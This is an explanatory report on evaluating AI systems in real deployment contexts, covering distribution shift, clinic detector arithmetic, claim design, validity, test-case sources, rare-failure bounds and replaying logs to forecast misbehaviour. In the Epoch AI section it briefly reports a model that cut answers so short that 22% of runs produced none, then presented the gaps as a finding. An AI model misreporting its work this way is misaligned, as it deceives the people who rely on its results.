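# Evaluating AI systems in the contexts where they are used: differences between groups, over time and with the wider environment

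## What can change between a test and real use

Evaluating an AI system in context means measuring how well it works under the conditions in which people use it. Its deployment context is the people, tasks, site, period, software and working routine around it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses much the same idea in its report on a pilot evaluation of chatbots. Its definition, taken from usability engineering, covers users, goals, tasks and resources, as well as the technical, physical, social and organisational environment.

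The figures that developers publish usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules, designed to compare models. A model that scores 90% on a benchmark may do better or worse in a particular hospital or school, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### How a benchmark produces a score

Suppose an evaluator has 500 science questions and an answer key. The evaluator puts each question into a prompt, sends it to the model under chosen settings, compares the reply with the key and reports the share of correct replies. Essays and summaries have no key, so a second language model often marks them against a written rubric. Each step involves choices, and nine countries and the European Union list many of them in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and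 Science. These choices include the format of the prompt, the amount of reasoning the model may do, the company that hosts the model (some hosts run compressed versions) and the number of attempts at each question. The number of attempts can change the score a great deal. If a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in five and gets five attempts, it scores 20% when the evaluator averages the attempts and about 67% when one success is enough.

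The test result holds for the cases tested, under the marking rule used, in one configuration of the software and with no user present. Outside the test, people use a system made up of the model, the hardware that serves it, a user interface and a harness. The harness is the software around the model, including its standing instructions, tools, memory, settings and control loop. Users also affect how well the system works. In a trial of chatbots with the public, people did far worse with a model's help than the model did alone.

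Benchmarks leave all this out on purpose. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) credits them with consistent and reproducible comparison, which is possible only if every model is given the same questions under the same rule. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) objects that benchmarking filters out the variability of the real world. Both are right, because the uniformity that makes comparison possible also removes that variability. NIST's draft guidance, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation but are useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

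A score depends partly on chance, even when the setting stays the same. A confidence interval is a range around the score that allows for this. If an evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true figure. A detector that catches 270 of 300 positive cases has a measured rate of 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 93%. One that catches 27 of 30 has the same measured rate, but its interval is about 74% to 97%.

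NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Uncertainty intervals for the wider population are broader because they also allow for the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. Neither interval allows for other kinds of questions, from people the benchmark's builders did not have in mind.

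### Distribution shift

Some notation makes that last problem precise. Let X stand for an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and Y for the correct answer or the outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of each pairing of input and answer, and it splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. The difference can be in P(X) (the frequency of each input), P(Y|X) (the probability of each answer given the input), or both. A spam filter built on office mail and then moved to a family's inbox undergoes a shift, probably in both.

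A change in case mix, or covariate shift, alters how often different inputs appear, P(X), but not how likely each correct answer is for a given input, P(Y|X). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Dark images become common, but what counts as a pedestrian stays the same. Such a shift can lower a model's score even if it handles each kind of input as well as before, because overall accuracy is an average over inputs. For example, a hypothetical form-reader that gets 95% of typed forms and 70% of handwritten forms right would score 92.5% in an office where 90% of forms are typed, but 82.5% where half are typed.

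In concept shift, the relation P(Y|X) changes, so the same input can have a different correct answer. For example, the answer to "Is the library open on Sunday?" can change when the council changes the hours. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, describes this as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what a predictive model learns.

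The joint distribution also splits into P(Y) × P(X|Y), which gives another kind of shift, called label shift or prior shift. The outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with that outcome look the same as before. In their paper on *dashi*, a software library for detecting shifts in health data, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) give seasonal variation in disease as an example. Flu has the same symptoms in January as in July, but far more people have it in January. Label shift is often the most damaging kind of shift for a detector.

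### One detector, two clinics

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a detector reads scans and raises an alert when it finds signs of a disease. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it correctly leaves unflagged, is also 90%. Two clinics each run it on 1,000 patients: a specialist clinic, where 30% of patients have the disease, and a screening clinic, where 3% do.

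| | Specialist clinic (30% positive) | Screening clinic (3% positive) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 300 | 30 |
| Correct alerts | 270 | 27 |
| Missed cases | 30 | 3 |
| Patients without the disease | 700 | 970 |
| False alerts | 70 | 97 |
| Correctly left alone | 630 | 873 |
| Correct alerts as a share of all alerts | 270 of 340 = 79% | 27 of 124 = 22% |

The bottom row is the positive predictive value, the chance that an alert is right. In general,

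positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of cases that are positive. At the specialist clinic a doctor can take an alert as strong evidence. At the screening clinic nearly four alerts in five are false, and staff may well learn to ignore them. Nothing in the model has changed. Its accuracy has not changed either, since it is right about 900 patients in 1,000 at both clinics, and at the screening clinic a detector that never raised an alert would beat it with 97%.

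The screening clinic could try adjusting the detector's operating threshold. Most detectors produce a score, and the operating threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert or takes an action in actual use. A higher threshold means fewer false alerts but more missed cases. To bring the positive predictive value back to 79% while still catching 90% of the sick, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.3%, and few detectors can achieve both.

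The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) would not reveal this problem. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or the prevalence, so it is the same at both clinics.

Label shift also affects calibration. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20 in 100 of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the disease. If the detector is well calibrated at the specialist clinic, a patient it rates at 50% at the screening clinic has a true risk of about 7%. Label shift therefore usually changes P(Y|X) as well, even though the disease looks the same in scans from both clinics. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models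 to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that researchers report calibration less often than measures of ranking such as the AUC, although poor calibration can lead to systematic over- or undertreatment.

*AETHER*, a study of a smartphone video system that checks the blood supply of transplanted tissue after surgery, found a positive predictive value of 0.71 in a group of patients where 24% had a problem. The study projects that this value would fall to about 0.29 at a more realistic prevalence of 5%.

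The projection, like the invented example, assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one population to the next. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat them as stable for practical purposes. That is a fair first approximation, but *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each point of added prevalence. At 0.1 points, the screening clinic's specificity would be nearly 93% and its positive predictive value about 28%, which is better than 22% but still poor. Accuracy can also vary with the kind of patient. In one study of an exercise test for heart disease, a positive result was 17 times as common in people with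 the disease as in people without it among those with normal or low blood pressure, but only 3.8 times as common among those with high blood pressure.

### Who, when and surroundings

Differences between a test and real use broadly come from who the system serves, when it is used, and the surroundings it is used in.

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a population as a weighted sum of the distributions of its groups. In this model, moving to a new population changes the weights but not the distributions. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of typed and handwritten forms. A system's average performance can hide poor results for one group until that group makes up half the users. Vocabulary, treatments and rules also change over time, and a model that isn't updated can become outdated.

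A system's surroundings include the site, the software and the routine in which its output is used. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes the PeopleLens, smart glasses that tell blind children who is near them. Its developers combined a leading model for locating people in an image with a face recogniser that had earlier shown more than 90% accuracy. On realistic data, in which people did not always face the camera, the combined system recognised 10% of the people.

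These sources of variation rarely occur alone. *Drift Happens* (2026) makes this point about shifts over time, and *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) makes it about shifts in general. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict employment. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland has a different mix of residents, and people with the same recorded characteristics may also have a different chance of being employed there.

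Combinations of changes are awkward to evaluate because their effects need not add up. For example, an invented app sorts patients' messages by urgency and is right about 90% of them, whatever their length. Then an update to the harness starts cutting off long messages, and the app is right about only 60% of those. Long messages make up 10% of those sent by younger patients and 50% of those sent by older patients. An evaluator who tests the old software on older patients finds no loss, and one who tests the new software on younger patients finds a loss of 3 points, from 90% to 87%. Adding the two results gives an expected loss of 3 points for older patients on the new software, but the actual loss is 15 points, from 90% to 75%. If patients write more long messages as they get used to the app, the loss will grow with no further change to the software.

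### Where the idea comes from

In medicine, testing has long continued after approval. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) note that drugs go through staged trials and that doctors, patients and manufacturers then report side effects from ordinary use, since trials can hardly anticipate every effect on people they under-represented. Such reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

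For a long time, machine learning researchers evaluated models mainly with benchmarks and public rankings rather than in the contexts where they would be used. This gave researchers common goals and did little harm while the models stayed in the laboratory. As models moved into use, some failed in health care, lending, wildlife conservation and education. One sepsis model, for example, did substantially worse in a hospital than its vendor had claimed. In 2019 a group of researchers proposed model cards, short documents that report a model's results separately for different groups of people. Weidinger and colleagues credit model cards with spreading that practice.

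Generative AI made the problem harder because a chatbot has no single intended use to test it against. According to figures cited by Weidinger and colleagues, by December 2023 fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people and the system interact, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. Proposals have come quickly since 2025. Jabbour and colleagues contrasted evaluation "in the wild" with evaluation in the laboratory, and Schwartz and colleagues laid out a six-stage process that starts from the concerns of the people affected. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a draft method that organisations can use to assemble tests to suit their own aims.

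Most work on this is still at the proposal stage, with few results. NIST's small 2025 pilot is an exception. It tested chatbots with preset prompts, with people trying to break them, and with people using them for everyday tasks. Annotators' judgements fed into a risk score from 0 to 10. A meal planner scored 6.30 on the preset prompts and 3.56 in everyday use, while a travel planner scored 0.72 and 3.06. The annotators' questions differed somewhat between the two settings, so the sizes of the gaps are not very reliable. One preset prompt asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", and prompts like this may explain part of the meal planner's high score.

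## Stating what the evaluation should show

"Does it work?" is too vague a question to test. In NIST's 2025 pilot, testers followed written instructions to plan a meal with the meal planner. Its risk score was 3.56 out of 10 based on annotators' labels of those conversations, but 2.03 based on the testers' own questionnaires. To test whether the planner works, evaluators have to decide whose judgement counts, among other things.

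### The parts of a claim

An evaluator can replace the question with a claim that a test could disprove. A complete claim specifies the users, cases, site, period, system version, comparator, outcome and largest acceptable loss.

The users include both the people who operate the system and the people it affects, such as nurses and their patients. The cases are the inputs that the claim covers, and it helps to list exclusions too. Naming the site and period matters because the mix of cases and the correct answers can differ between sites and change over time. The version covers the model, the harness and its settings, since changing any of them can change the result.

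An evaluation should compare the system with whatever people would use otherwise. A system that gets 85% of cases right is better than staff who get 80% right but worse than staff who get 90% right. Yet many evaluations lack a human or other non-AI baseline, as Keller, Steed and Bergman observe in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, suggests comparing a system with its previous version, with people doing equivalent work or with similar systems. It also advises evaluators to list the failures they will not tolerate, however rarely they occur, and to keep retesting until they are fixed.

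The outcome is what the evaluation measures, together with the rule for judging it. The largest acceptable loss is how much worse than the comparator the system can do on that outcome and still be worth using, perhaps because it is faster or cheaper. The evaluator should set this limit before seeing any results, to avoid being tempted to choose a figure that the system happens to meet.

Suppose a firm will accept losing up to 2 percentage points of accuracy to use a cheap form-reader. Two tests each measure a loss of half a point, and a report could truthfully say "no significant difference" about both. In the larger test, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.5, so the firm can go ahead. In the smaller test, it runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 3, so the firm can't tell whether the loss is acceptable.

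### Four levels of testing

The same system can face a test at four levels, and the cost rises steeply from one to the next.

| Level | What the evaluator does | Cost | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Sends fixed questions to the model and scores the replies automatically | Low: mostly computing time | The effect of the harness, the safeguards and the users |
| Whole system | Runs realistic cases through the finished product, with its tools, memory and filters | Moderate: a faithful copy of the working environment, and experts to write and mark cases | What people will ask, notice, believe or ignore |
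| People with the system | Gives real tasks to the intended users, with and without the system | High: recruitment, participants' time and ethical safeguards | Whether better work on the tasks leads to better results later |
| Final outcomes | Follows what happens to patients, pupils or customers | Highest: many cases over months or years | Which part of the system or routine made the difference, and whether a later version would do the same |

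Evaluations at different levels can show different things about an invented "fact". A test of a model alone may find a false date. A test of a customer-service chatbot may find a made-up refund policy, which is Singapore AISI's example. A test with customers would show whether they believe the policy, and a study of outcomes would show whether they lose money because of it.

Lower-level tests are still needed when a system is tested at a higher level. If deaths in a hospital do not fall after it installs an alarm, the alarm may be inaccurate, the nurses may ignore it, or there may be no free beds, and evaluators can only find out which by testing at lower levels. The level of testing required depends on the claim. A company that says its software transcribes speech with few errors can stop at testing the whole system, but one that says its software saves doctors an hour a day has to test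 it with doctors.

### Measurement validity

A test at the right level can still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about criteria from claims about constructs. A criterion, such as accuracy on the questions in a certain textbook, can be measured directly, while a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, is abstract and can only be measured indirectly. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured.

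Their example is a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They consider this reasonable evidence that it can answer textbook linear algebra questions, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Even the claim about linear algebra needs checking, because the Olympiad is for school pupils and does not cover that subject.

Salaudeen and colleagues list five kinds of validity. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, gives the example of a model that scores 95% on medical questions from textbooks.

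- Content validity: do the questions cover the complaints that patients bring?
- Criterion validity: do models with higher scores also give advice that doctors rate more highly?
- Construct validity: does the score reflect medical knowledge, or memory of the textbook?
- External validity: does the result hold for vague, rambling messages?
- Consequential validity: what happens once people rely on the score, for example if developers start training models to pass this one test?

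Making a test larger does not fix poor validity. The Stanford chapter describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose problems come from a popular tutorial site. The rankings barely change between runs, but the top models are the ones that trained on that site, so the benchmark measures memory rather than coding skill. More problems from the same site would only make the estimate of memory more precise. The chapter defines a test as valid if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. The scores alone cannot establish this, because memory and skill can produce the same ones. An evaluator who suspects memorisation could write new problems of similar difficulty and check whether the ranking stays the same.

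A test that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. Salaudeen and colleagues use this point to argue against the habit of discarding imperfect benchmarks. This is good practical advice, since nobody can build a new test for every claim.

### Claims with stated limits

Automated driving offers a model for limiting claims to specific conditions. A driving system's operational design domain is the conditions in which its maker designed it to drive, including places, types of road, weather and traffic. A maker might limit a car to mapped city streets, at speeds below 45 miles an hour and when there is no snow. Evidence from those conditions does not show how the car would handle a snowy mountain road. For a chatbot, the equivalent limits might cover languages, users' ages, topics and when it must hand over to a person.

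Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, call the domain "part of the claim itself" and use data on automated cars to show what can go wrong when people leave it out. Under its earlier rules, California required companies testing these cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when automated driving stopped and a human took over. The state's motor vehicle department says these figures are not a comparison of companies, though they look like a safety ranking. A company that tests on difficult streets will tend to have more disengagements than one that tests in quiet suburbs. Federal crash reports are not adjusted for miles driven, some of their details are unverified, and several reports can describe the same crash.

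The choice of measure can change which of two operators looks safer. In an invented example, operator A reports 20 crashes and operator B reports 10, so B looks safer. But A drove 10 million miles and B only 2 million, so A had 2 crashes per million miles and B had 5, which makes A look safer. A drove 9 million of its miles in suburbs, with 9 crashes, and 1 million in the city, with 11, while B drove only in the city. On city streets, A had 11 crashes per million miles and B had 5, so B looks safer again, although with so few crashes chance could account for much of the gap. Severe crashes are rare, and Lin and colleagues estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in them.

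Their remedy is an "evaluation contract", in which an evaluator states, before interpreting any data, the quality being evaluated, the exposure (here, miles driven), the domain, how events get into the records, and who controls the data and chose the comparator. The last item matters because the operator usually has the best data and also an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues have not tested the contract, and their case is based on one industry. Still, a careful evaluator would want most of this information anyway, and some of it, such as exposure, may be impossible to recover if nobody logged it from the start.

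### Two proposals for measuring real use

Two proposals from 2026 would measure what happens when people use an AI system. One is the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, which Schwartz and Waters (2026) describe in *Real-World AI Evaluation*. FRAME plans a shared "testing sandbox" in which thousands of remote participants carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. Participants may use, work around or abandon the system, and they report what they did. Scripted chats run through the same tasks with no person involved. Human scorers and a language model apply the same rubrics to both, so comparing the scores shows how real users change the results. A "metrics hub" turns the results into indicators, such as how much work people had to redo.

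Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, start from the individual user. They define a system's utility as a change in what a person can do:

U = C(after) − C(before)

Here C is a list of measures, such as decision quality, retention of skills and safety, for one kind of person with one goal in one setting. They prefer to keep each measure and each group separate, because an average can hide harm. In their hypothetical example, a coding assistant that scores 89% on a benchmark has a utility of +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review.

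The formula needs care, because people also improve without AI. Suppose a junior programmer scores 50 on an unaided test before getting the assistant and 60 six months later, while similar colleagues without the assistant go from 50 to 70. The programmer has improved by 10 points, but would probably have scored 10 points higher without the assistant. Mondal and Bhardwaj's measurement stage includes a comparison with people working alone, which evaluators should treat as essential.

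FRAME would suit a buyer choosing between products, since it can have many people do the same tasks before the buyer signs a contract. Mondal and Bhardwaj's method suits an organisation that can follow its own staff for months. Neither has produced results yet. FRAME has not published formulas for its indicators, and a panel working in a simulated hospital is still in a very different setting from a real one. Mondal and Bhardwaj support their case with 28 deployments in which good benchmark results often failed to carry over to actual use, but a collection of cases can't show how common such failures are.

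### Can results from one context be compared or scaled?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that automated tests scale to large numbers of results and treat different models consistently. A study of one clinic's nurses and patients lacks both advantages. Singapore AISI favours testing in context but concedes that the results are hard to compare across deployments. If every hospital runs its study differently, the field could end up with many findings that nobody can combine.

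A hospital usually needs to compare two products, or one product with its present routine, on its own patients, and a local test does that well. It rarely needs to compare itself with other hospitals. For wider comparisons, evaluators can keep the tasks local and standardise the rest. NIST began a programme of this kind in July 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), organisations supply their own data and task, and NIST measures leading models on them with the same metrics. Standard reports would also help. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for outside assessors and tries it on two systems.

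The reply is less convincing about scale. NIST's programme tests models without their users, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports its warning that early results may not predict performance in all real uses. Studies with people remain slow and expensive. Mondal and Bhardwaj answer that the cost should be weighed against the harm of a bad deployment. This is persuasive for a sepsis alarm, but much less so for software that drafts meeting notes.

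### How far the evidence goes for medical devices

Even in medicine, few AI products have public evidence on final outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. They searched a database of medical papers for each device together with terms such as "mortality". They also collected trial numbers from the FDA's device summaries and looked for publications from those trials.

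Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Only three devices (0.2%) had been evaluated on patient-centred outcomes, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The main measure in 28 of the 34 trials was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for these outcomes. One reason for the lack of trial evidence is that most of these devices reach the market by a route that requires "substantial equivalence" to an existing device but no new clinical trial.

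The count leaves out companies' unpublished studies and may miss unregistered ones, and the team could not open every FDA summary. The team counted a trial as patient-centred only if its primary measure was, so a trial that recorded deaths as a secondary measure would not count. The team's own table also lists four of the 34 trials as retrospective. The review had no comparison group of ordinary devices, so it cannot show that AI is worse in this respect.

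Other searches found more testing. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reported on a review in which 505 of 903 devices (56%) had clinical performance studies when the FDA cleared them. MedTech Dive covered another review, which found 148 devices with prospective validation, 22 of them in randomised trials. So the figure of 34 understates how much clinical testing takes place. The figure of three is harder to dismiss, though it does not mean that the other devices fail. A developer would need an outcome trial to claim that a device prevents heart attacks, but not to claim that it can measure a heart chamber on a scan.

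### A claim for a triage tool

An invented clinic is considering a tool that reads appointment requests and suggests to a nurse which patients need care the same day. The vendor's claim is:

> The tool is 94% accurate and gets urgent patients seen sooner.

If 5% of requests are urgent, a tool that called every request routine would be 95% accurate. "Sooner" has no comparator, and the claim names no patients, period or version. The clinic rewrites it:

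> From 1 March to 31 August 2027, nurses at the Eastfield clinic who see the tool's suggestions will decide on urgent requests a median of at least 30 minutes sooner than nurses working without it.

> This figure is the difference between the two groups' median times. The share of urgent requests they recognise will be at most 3 percentage points lower than for nurses without the tool, and the share of routine requests they wrongly mark as urgent will be at most 2 points higher. The claim covers version 3.2 of the tool, with settings frozen on 1 February, and written requests in English or Spanish from adults who are not pregnant. A request is urgent if the doctor who later sees the patient records that they needed care that day, or if the patient goes to an emergency department within seven days for the same complaint. If the tool ever labels a report of crushing chest pain as routine, the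 clinic will switch it off.

This claim is about people using the system and does not cover survival. To test it, the clinic has to add a question to the doctors' form before March. The doctors' answers may be imperfect, since a doctor can often guess how the nurse ranked a patient.

Suppose 26,000 requests arrive and the clinic assigns half of them at random to nurses with the tool. Each half contains 650 urgent requests. Nurses without the tool recognise 598 (92%) and nurses with it recognise 605 (93%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 points worse to 4 points better, so the tool stays within the 3-point limit. After the first month, with 100 urgent requests in each half, the same percentages would have given an interval from 6 points worse to 8 points better, and the clinic would have had to continue the evaluation. The clinic must still check the waiting times and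 the false alarms. If the vendor releases version 3.3 in September, the claim does not cover that version.

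## Collecting test cases that resemble real use

Once a claim specifies the cases it covers, the evaluator has to find some, and their source limits what the test can estimate. The clinic in the triage example could take cases from last year's appointment requests, while a vendor with no customers yet would have to write or borrow them.

### Where cases come from

| Source | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
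|---|---|---|
| Random sample of logs | How often each result occurs in present use | Few rare failures, and nothing from people who do not use the system yet |
| An organisation's own past work | Whether the system does that work to the organisation's standard | Small sets, usually chosen by hand |
| Public conversation sets | Rough rates, and differences between developers' models | Old conversations, from volunteers |
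| Written or deliberately hard cases | Whether the system fails in a given situation, however rare | No information on how often the situation arises |

A sample is random if every case in the log has the same chance of selection, so a folder of conversations that staff found interesting does not qualify. Even a random sample covers only what the log contains. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT but left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so their results describe only the conversations that remained. A clinic whose patients send photographs of rashes would lose many of its most important cases if it left out attachments.

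The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses 240 past projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares it with two benchmarks whose tasks experts wrote from scratch, APEX-Agents and OpenAI's GDPval. The RLI's projects took an average of 29 hours, according to the freelancers. The projects are real, but they over-represent design and video because the RLI includes only those whose results judges could assess by looking or listening. GDPval covers 44 occupations and supplies only the files each task needs. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law, and adds irrelevant files to imitate a messy office. Its developers also used language models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how far this took the tasks from ordinary work.

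In February 2026 the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the RLI. The RLI's projects are longer and mostly visual, which probably explains much of the gap. By July the best RLI score had risen to 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In all three sets the system gets a single request and, unlike a freelancer, cannot ask the client questions.

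### Reference answers

Past work often comes with a reference answer, which for the RLI is the file the freelancer delivered. Human judges compare the AI's work with that file. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the headline score is the share of projects in which the judges rate the AI's work at least as good. GDPval's judges also compare the AI's work with a professional's and can declare a tie. This method suits work with no single correct answer, such as a floor plan, but Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about whether the judges think like paying customers or go by appearances. APEX-Agents instead has a language model check each answer against a list of facts.

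The only answers in the logs are the old system's, which may be wrong, so somebody has to write reference answers. A sound procedure is to have two people who know the work answer each case separately, without seeing the system's output, and a third settle disagreements. The rate at which the first two agree is also a benchmark for the system. If two nurses agree on 90% of requests, a system that agrees with either of them 90% of the time is doing about as well as a colleague.

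A language model can mark far more cases than people can, but its mistakes matter a lot when failures are rare. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10 replies out of 100,000, and the marking model catches all 10 but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. The marking model would then report about 110 failures, 11 times the true number. Evaluators should therefore hand-check a random sample of the replies it flagged and of those it passed.

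Reference answers can also leak or become outdated. Some of the RLI's finished projects are online, so the RLI blocks the sites that host them. About 5% of GDPval's public tasks are set at a date that has now passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has built a test from its own work, beginning in February 2026 with one researcher's regular tasks. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a task counted as completed only if the researcher would want to use the result in practice. The AI completed none of the tasks. He also recorded forecasts, such as a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI could move a whole article from a draft to Epoch's website and newsletter.

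By October the test had grown to 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each of six models got roughly the context a new employee would, a workspace and a Google account, then made one attempt with no human help. Epoch marked the results against the standards it sets for staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced none, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was studying.

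Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but Fable scored 17 points higher on Epoch's own tasks. In October, GPT-6 Astra had led Fable 5.1 by three points on the index, but the two had tied on the tasks.

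When Epoch chooses a model for its staff, the 17-point gap is more relevant than the tie. Other organisations should be more cautious about relying on that gap, because two tasks in a set of 11 are enough to produce it if one model scores 95% on both and the other scores zero.

Epoch also dropped a simple charting task in October because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. Dropping tasks that AI can already do keeps the test informative about what AI cannot yet do, but the average score then understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

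### Correcting for too many hard cases

Evaluators often include more hard cases than occur in real use, because those are the cases where systems fail. They can correct for this if they know how common hard cases are.

In an invented example, an assistant gets 200 of 1,000 hard cases wrong (20%) and 20 of 1,000 easy ones (2%). Over the whole test, its error rate is 11%. But if only 5% of cases in actual use are hard:

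error rate in use = (0.05 × 20%) + (0.95 × 2%) = 1.0% + 1.9% = 2.9%

An evaluator can get the same result by weighting each case by its group's share of actual use divided by the group's share of the test. Each hard case then counts as 0.1 of a case (5% / 50%) and each easy one as 1.9 (95% / 50%).

The 95% interval for the corrected rate is about 2.1% to 3.7%. A random sample of 2,000 cases would give a slightly narrower interval, 2.2% to 3.6%, because nearly two thirds of the errors in use come from easy cases. But it would contain only about 100 hard cases, so the interval for their error rate would be 12% to 28%, compared with 18% to 22% in the half-and-half test. Extra hard cases are therefore useful to an evaluator who cares most about them, but unnecessary for estimating only the overall rate.

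The correction depends on the 5% share of hard cases. That figure has to come from a random sample of real cases, sorted by a rule that ignores whether the system got them right. If the true share is 10%, the error rate in use is 3.8%. The hard cases in the test must also be about as hard as those in use. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" meet neither condition. They are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and nobody knows what share of ordinary traffic they represent.

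### When a test finds no failures

A test that finds no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a simple rule:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 cases with no failures, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate still extends up to about 0.1%. At that rate, a service that handles a million messages a day would have 1,000 failures a day. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to 100,000 replies, where a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

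The rule assumes that the cases are an independent, random sample of real use and that the marker catches every failure. If the marker catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If the 3,000 cases are 30 questions, each reworded 100 times, the evaluator may learn little more than from 30 cases, for which the limit is about 10%.

Ruling out a failure that occurs once in ten million cases would take 30 million random cases. Evaluators need cases designed to provoke failures that are both rare and severe. As a compromise, Williams and colleagues suggest that future work sample more heavily from conversations where failure is likely and then correct the estimate, as in the example of hard and easy cases.

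### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer about to release a model has no logs of people using it, but it does have logs for the previous one. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that uses them, called deployment simulation:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keeping everything that came before each message.
2. Remove the old model's reply and the rest of the conversation.
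3. Have the new model write a reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
4. Classify the replies. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model with fixed instructions marks each reply for the known kinds.
5. Calculate the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour. This is the forecast.
6. After release, apply the same marking to real conversations with the new model and compare.

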